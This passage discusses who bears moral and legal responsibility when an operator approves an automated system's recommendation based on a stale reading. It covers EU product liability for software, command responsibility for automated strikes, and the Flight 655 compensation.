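| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Mainly the manufacturer and the managers, because the operator could not have known that the reading was old |

The last answer fits the facts best because it bases responsibility on what each person knew and could have changed. If the screen had shown the age of the reading and the operator had been free to take ten minutes, deciding in 20 seconds would have been her choice, and much of the responsibility would be hers.

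The companies would probably face legal liability too. Under European rules for products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so the family could claim compensation from the manufacturer for a defect without proving negligence. Article 14 would help them argue that the system was defective, since an operator who can't see how old the data is can hardly monitor the system properly.

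If the 20-second approval had launched an air strike, the victims' families would have a much weaker case. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake usually isn't one. Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates whom they effectively control, but a program can't commit a crime. *Why Command Responsibility May Not Be a Solution* (2023) examines whether a commander could have that kind of control over a machine. A state can still owe compensation for breaking the laws of war, but it may deny breaking them. The US Navy punished nobody over Flight 655, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on it, without admitting legal liability.
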